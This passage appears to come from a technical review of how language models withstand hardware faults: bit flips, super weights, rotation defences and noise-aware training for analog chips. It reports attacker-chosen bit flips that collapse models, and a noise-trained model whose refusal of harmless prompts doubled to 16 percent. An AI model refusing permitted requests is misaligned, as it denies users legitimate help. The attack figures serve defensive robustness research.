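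The rotation replaces rare, large output errors with more frequent, smaller ones, but the average squared error stays the same. If each weight independently has an error with variance s², the output error has variance s²·Σx², and a rotation leaves Σx² unchanged. Before the rotation, the top bit of the weight on channel 706 has a 0.03 percent chance of flipping, which would change the output by 6Δ. Afterwards, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of 512 top bits flips, but each flip changes the output by only 0.27Δ. Networks A and B in the first section differ in the same way.

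This makes the model less dependent on single weights, but not on single neurons, because the rotation acts on values that the previous layer has already computed. If the neuron that produces the 6 fails, all 512 shares disappear.

### What the rotation gains and costs

The table gives results for random flips at the same error rate, with 1,000 trials per model. A failure is a perplexity above 100.

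| Model | Failures, ordinary | Worst perplexity, ordinary | Failures, rotated | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

A model that has no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The drop from one or two failures to none in the first three models is therefore weak evidence, and the much lower worst perplexity is better evidence. QuaRot, an earlier rotation method designed to compress models, did equally well in this test.

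Liu and Chen's rotation protects small models better than QuaRot does when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Without rotation, the eight models they tested exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 chosen flips. OPT-125M withstood 40 flips with QuaRot and 79 with Liu and Chen's rotation. With either method, the five largest models did not exceed a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips.

A control experiment supports the idea that large channels cause the fragility. Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned channels to it at random, so the largest channels no longer received the most mixing. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.3 with the intended assignment and about 181,000 with the random one. The intended assignment did better in all 12 such comparisons.

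On an Nvidia H200 processor, the rotation added 5 to 14 percent to the time for reading a prompt and 0.5 to 10 percent to the time for generating each token. It increased storage by less than 0.6 percent. It does not protect word embeddings, normalisation weights or the scale factors that convert stored integers back into weights, and an error in one scale factor changes a whole group of weights.

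### Super weights

Research on single weights in language models began by removing weights rather than flipping their bits. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They called such weights "super weights". Llama-7B has one, according to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, only slightly reduced the model's quality.

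Super weights usually lie in the output matrix of an early layer's feed-forward part. The super weight multiplies the output of a strongly active neuron, which produces a very large value in one output channel. Every later layer adds its own output to what it receives, so this value passes through the model almost unchanged. It appears in the same position whatever the prompt. Overall, it makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, their probability rises sharply and the model stops producing meaningful text.

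A very large value can also affect all the other channels through normalisation. Many language models divide each layer's inputs by their root mean square. If a layer has 4,096 channels, one with a value of 1,000 and the rest with values near 1, the root mean square is about 15.7, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.06. If a fault removes the large value, the ordinary values stay near 1, almost 16 times larger than they should be.

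Losing a super weight removes a contribution the model depends on, whereas the bit flips Liu and Chen studied add a large wrong one. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight Apple lists is in the feed-forward part, while the bit Liu and Chen found is in the attention part, which combines information from different tokens.

### Do newer models have them?

The evidence on newer models is mixed, partly because researchers have looked for super weights in different ways. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed weights from ten models. For five models, they used the positions that Yu and colleagues published, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 9.6 to 42,024, and removing one from Mistral-7B made its perplexity infinite. They also ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine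 positions produced the largest spikes on every text, so the dependence does not come from particular inputs.

For the other five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they removed the two largest weights instead, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the effect is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had found that removing large weights is mostly harmless and that spikes in the activations identify a super weight. The five models may therefore have super weights that this test missed.

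Two other studies found that language models depend strongly on small parts of the network. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin (2026) reports that silencing only 3 to 10 chosen neurons destroys a model's language ability. Most of these neurons are in the same kind of matrix as super weights. This is more direct evidence about neurons than any test on single weights, although it concerns small groups rather than single neurons. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* covers models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and reports that a very small number of these experts are critical.

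### Training language models with weight noise

In theory, weight noise should discourage such dependence, because a large activation magnifies the noise in a weight just as it magnifies a flipped bit. Training could lower the resulting penalty by shrinking the largest activations.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of weight-noise training on language models. They prepared Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B for analog chips, which store weights as imprecise conductances. They lacked access to the original training data, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1 percent of the amount it was originally trained on. They then trained a copy of each model, with noise added to its weights, to match the original's next-token probabilities. In a smaller test on web text, training on the text itself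 instead of on these probabilities lowered average accuracy by 8 points.

The noise and clipping followed Joshi and colleagues' hardware-aware training, but each output had its own scale instead of sharing one across the layer. The noise had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight leading to the same output. The software also rounded each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits. Training on 96 graphics processors took about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini and 90 for Llama-3.2-1B.

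Büchel and colleagues then simulated the programming errors of a real phase-change memory chip, drawing random errors ten times per test. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent. LLM-QAT trains a model with rounded weights, and SpinQuant rotates a model before rounding its weights. The SpinQuant figures are for the more accurate of two versions.

| Model | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, noise |
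|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit weights | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Trained with noise and clipping | 68.4 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit weights | 65.7 | 60.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit weights | 67.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 33.0 |

Training with noise and clipping gave the best accuracy under noise for both models. For Llama-3.2-1B, however, noise lowered accuracy by 2.3 points both with this training and with LLM-QAT, so the advantage over LLM-QAT came entirely from higher accuracy without noise. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the training lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy without noise from 45.8 to 36.3 percent but raised its accuracy with noise from 22.6 to 30.8 percent.

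Noise also weakened some safety behaviour. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82 percent of harmful prompts without noise and 73 percent with it, while the trained version refused about 81 percent either way. Noise did not lower the original Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate for harmful prompts. The trained version refused more of them, but it also refused 16 percent of harmless prompts, up from 8 percent.

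### Clipping, signal size and single weights

Büchel and colleagues found that clipping improved robustness more than noise did, and that combining the two worked best. They explain that with fewer extreme weights, as in Rasch and colleagues' networks, typical weights use more of the conductance range and so produce larger signals. Another of their tests supports this explanation: when they divided the matrices into smaller blocks and scaled each block to its own largest weight, the original Phi-3-mini gained 1.8 points under noise without further training. The noise-trained model gained nothing because its weights already had a narrow range.

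SpinQuant's results show that rotation does not help with every kind of fault. It helps when faults are rare and large, but it leaves the average squared error unchanged, and on an analog chip almost every weight has a small error. This explains why SpinQuant did not help here, but not why it did worse than the original model. Rounding to 4 bits may have contributed.

The scores also varied less between noise draws after training. On the mathematics problems, the standard deviation fell from 8.1 to 1.0 points for Phi-3-mini, but only from 1.7 to 1.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. If a model depends on a few sensitive weights, its accuracy should vary a lot, because each noise draw affects those weights differently. The smaller variation could therefore mean that the trained model depends less on single weights, but larger signals would also reduce the variation.

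Büchel and colleagues measured accuracy with all the weights disturbed at once, so their results don't show how much the model depends on single weights or neurons. Phi-3-mini would be a good model for testing this, because Apple lists six super weights in it. When Subramanian and colleagues set these six to zero in the original model, perplexity rose from 9.5 to 3,543. Repeating this on the noise-trained version would show whether it still depends on them. Clipping may have reduced any of these weights that were unusually large, but training could have restored the large activation in another way, for instance by making the neuron before the weight more active.

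Starting noise training earlier might help more. Büchel and colleagues compared two versions of RoBERTa, an older language model. One received hardware-aware training during both general training on large amounts of text and training on specific tasks, and the other only during training on the tasks. Under noise, the first scored 85.2 on average and the second 83.3. About two thirds of the difference came from one small task, and the first version was trained on that task without weight noise. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out noise when there is little training data.

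### Related work from 2026

There seems to be no 2026 study yet that trains a language model with weight or gradient noise and then flips bits or removes neurons. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing using low-rank adapters* avoids retraining the whole model by keeping the analog weights fixed and training small additional modules to compensate for the analog chip's errors. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also adapts language models without full retraining. These methods take less computation than full retraining, but they leave any super weights unchanged if the original weights stay fixed.

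The closest work to gradient noise is *ECRAM Switching-Curve-Aware Analog Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models*, which trains a model with 70 million weights using the imperfect weight updates measured on a memory device. The errors in these updates stay in the weights, as gradient noise does, but they depend on how the device responds and need not average to zero. The aim is to make training work on such devices, not to prepare the model for later faults.

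*TrainSDC* (2026) examines bit flips during the training of SmolLM2, a small language model. In the main experiment, faults occurred in 1 percent of training steps and corrupted 100,000 values each time. Faults in the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how strongly one token attends to another, had lasting effects. Most faults in the feed-forward part caused a large disturbance that faded as training continued. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian similarly found that the query, key and value matrices were the most sensitive to analog noise in trained models. Super weights, by contrast, are in the feed-forward part, so the most fragile part of a language model seems to depend on the kind of fault.
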